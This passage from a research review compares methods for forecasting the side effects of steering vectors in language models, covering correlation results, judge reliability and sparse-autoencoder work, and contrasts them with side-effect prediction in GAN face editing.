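| *Needs steering:* side effects of the most similar steered behaviour | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |
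| Best possible, given measurement noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The full forecast beats every other method that needs no steering, but is still far from the limit set by noise. When the *affected* behaviour was the new one, the forecast scored 0.269, 0.341 and 0.365. Whitened cosine similarity did about as well in the Gemma models (0.275 and 0.320) but worse in Qwen (0.208).

These figures somewhat overstate how well side effects can be forecast, because they cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours whose readers worked reliably on unsteered text. With all 67 included, the correlations for a new steered behaviour fall to 0.221, 0.299 and 0.267. The affected behaviour's average then predicts better in the smaller Gemma model, and the reader predicts better without W in the larger one.

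Ong and colleagues also used measured side effects to choose λ. For each forecast, they took the value that worked best on the other behaviours, so the effects being predicted did not influence the choice. But someone with a new model would have no such measurements. With λ fixed, the correlations were 0.269, 0.326 and 0.352, and leaving out W gave better results in the larger Gemma model.

Testers also need to know whether a behaviour will go up or down. Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, the forecast got the sign right 68%, 78% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain cosine similarity reached 66%, 75% and 67%, and its differences from the full forecast are too small to rule out chance. The forecast's advantage over cosine similarity is therefore clearer for ranking a whole set of side effects than for the signs of the strongest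 predictions.

The strongest predictions also catch only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, although they get the sign right for at least 90% of those they catch. A tester would have to flag half of all pairs to catch 62% to 69% of these largest effects. The forecast could help testers decide what to test first, but unflagged behaviours still need testing.

Most of the remaining error comes from the readers. When Ong and colleagues refitted them to activation shifts and side effects measured during steering, the correlations for a new steered behaviour rose to 0.65–0.70. The readers trained on ordinary text had reached 0.33 with the same shifts in the smaller Gemma model. Classifiers trained on StyleGAN's unedited w codes failed similarly. Readers fitted to the results of edits work better, but fitting them requires steering the model, which the forecast was meant to avoid.

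### Size, hidden links and the judge

The forecast ranks side effects but doesn't give their size in points. Size depends mostly on the affected behaviour, because some behaviours change easily whichever vector is applied. In the three models, the affected behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in size, while the steered behaviour alone explained 5% to 15%. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar result for vectors computed in one setting and tested in another, where the size of the effect depended mainly on the test setting.

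A behaviour's average sensitivity predicts large effects better than the forecast does. When the average was used to pick five behaviours for each vector, 42% to 54% of them had effects in the largest tenth of those measured, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast. But calculating the average requires steering the same model with many other vectors, so it suits a company that has already built a matrix for its model and wants to add one more vector.

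Without a matrix, the length of Wv still roughly predicts a vector's total side effects. Ranking vectors by this length correlated with ranking them by total side effects at 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65. After adjusting for the different strengths at which the vectors were tested, these correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first is no longer clearly different from zero.

Some couplings may not show up in ordinary text. There was little or no sign of the hidden behaviours before Hahm and colleagues brought them out by steering. Ong's forecast would probably miss such behaviours, because a reader trained on unsteered answers would have almost no examples of them to learn from.

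Both the forecast and the measurements depend on the same judge. If the judge mistook a confident tone for thoroughness, the readers would learn that mistake, and a forecast of thoroughness would look accurate even if it had really predicted a change in tone. A second judge, from the Qwen family, agreed closely on the answers it re-scored, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The judge agreed less well with one of the researchers, who rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted, without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between the researcher's ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the chosen standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours.

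The three models are also small, and the Gemma models were steered by at most a tenth of the average activation length. Straight lines fitted the scores fairly well in these ranges. A forecast based on one matrix W may do worse at the much higher strengths that people sometimes use.

No independent test of the forecast seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *STR* (2026), a September paper on reducing side effects, cites the forecast among earlier work. Raj's study tests cosine similarity but not W and the readers.

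There is separate evidence that side effects can be forecast for sparse autoencoder features. In June 2026 Duan tried to predict the number of other features that steering with a given feature would disturb. The predictors included how much other features' directions crowd its own, how often it is active alongside them, and how directly it changes the scores of possible next tokens. Predicted and measured counts had rank correlations of 0.56 in GPT-2 small, 0.61 in Pythia-70M, 0.38 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.63 in Llama-3.1-8B.

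The most informative statistic differed between models, and so did the benefit of using the predictions to choose features. In Llama, the features Duan predicted to be clean disturbed about a quarter fewer other features per unit of effect than those predicted to be messy (0.209 against 0.281), but their effects were no more consistent across contexts. In Pythia, the features predicted to be clean had more consistent effects but did not disturb fewer other features.

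Predicting whether a vector will reach its own target is much easier than predicting its side effects. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) applies the model's final step, which turns activations into token scores, to activations from earlier layers and measures how well a concept can be read from them. Across 24 concept families in five models, this measure predicted steering success with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

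### Forecasts in image editing

InterFaceGAN's linear model in effect forecasts side effects, although Shen and colleagues used it mainly to explain and remove them. It predicts that an edit along direction i changes attribute j by αλⱼnᵢᵀnⱼ. The same edit along direction j may change attribute i by a different amount, but the change must have the same sign. *Multi-Attribute Balanced Sampling for Disentangled GAN Controls* recomputed the InterFaceGAN directions for glasses, gender, smile and age in PGGAN, edited 2,000 faces along each and scored them again. In all six pairs of attributes, the two effects had the same sign, though some were tiny.

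The sizes don't fit. These are the results for glasses and age, where the age direction makes a face younger:

| Direction added | Change in glasses score | Change in youth score |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0.39 | −0.29 |
| Youth | −0.04 | 0.15 |

If we divide each side effect by the same score's response to its own direction, αλⱼ cancels and only the cosine similarity nᵢᵀnⱼ should remain. This gives −0.29/0.15 = −1.93 for the youth column and −0.04/0.39 = −0.10 for the glasses column. The two results should be equal, but they differ, and the first is below −1, the lowest possible cosine similarity.

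One likely reason is that the scores have limits. Most faces from this generator are already young and without glasses, so an edit towards youth can't raise the youth score or lower the glasses score much. Adding glasses makes faces look older, and the youth score has plenty of room to fall. The linear model therefore predicts the signs of side effects in PGGAN but not their sizes. In language models, a symmetric measure gets many of the signs wrong as well.

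Later image research came closer to a forecast that follows the edit through the network. *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs* (2022) looks for directions that change one part of a picture, such as the mouth, and leave the rest alone. It estimates the change in the rest of the picture from the generator's Jacobian J_b, which gives the response of every pixel there to a small change in each number of the code:

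squared change in the background ≈ α²‖J_b n‖².

Like Wv, J_b n is a direction multiplied by a matrix that describes the network's effect on it. The formula predicts how much the pixels will change, but not whether the face will look older.

*Hijack-GAN* (2020) trains a small "proxy" network to predict a picture's attributes directly from its code, and uses it to steer a generator whose inner workings are hidden. The proxy needed three layers for PGGAN and eight for StyleGAN. It could also forecast side effects, including non-linear ones, by predicting all of a picture's attributes from the edited code before the generator draws it. But its training examples are unedited codes, so it might make the same kind of mistake as Ong's readers.

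Image editors need a forecast less, though, because they can quickly generate a few thousand edited faces and score them with a classifier.
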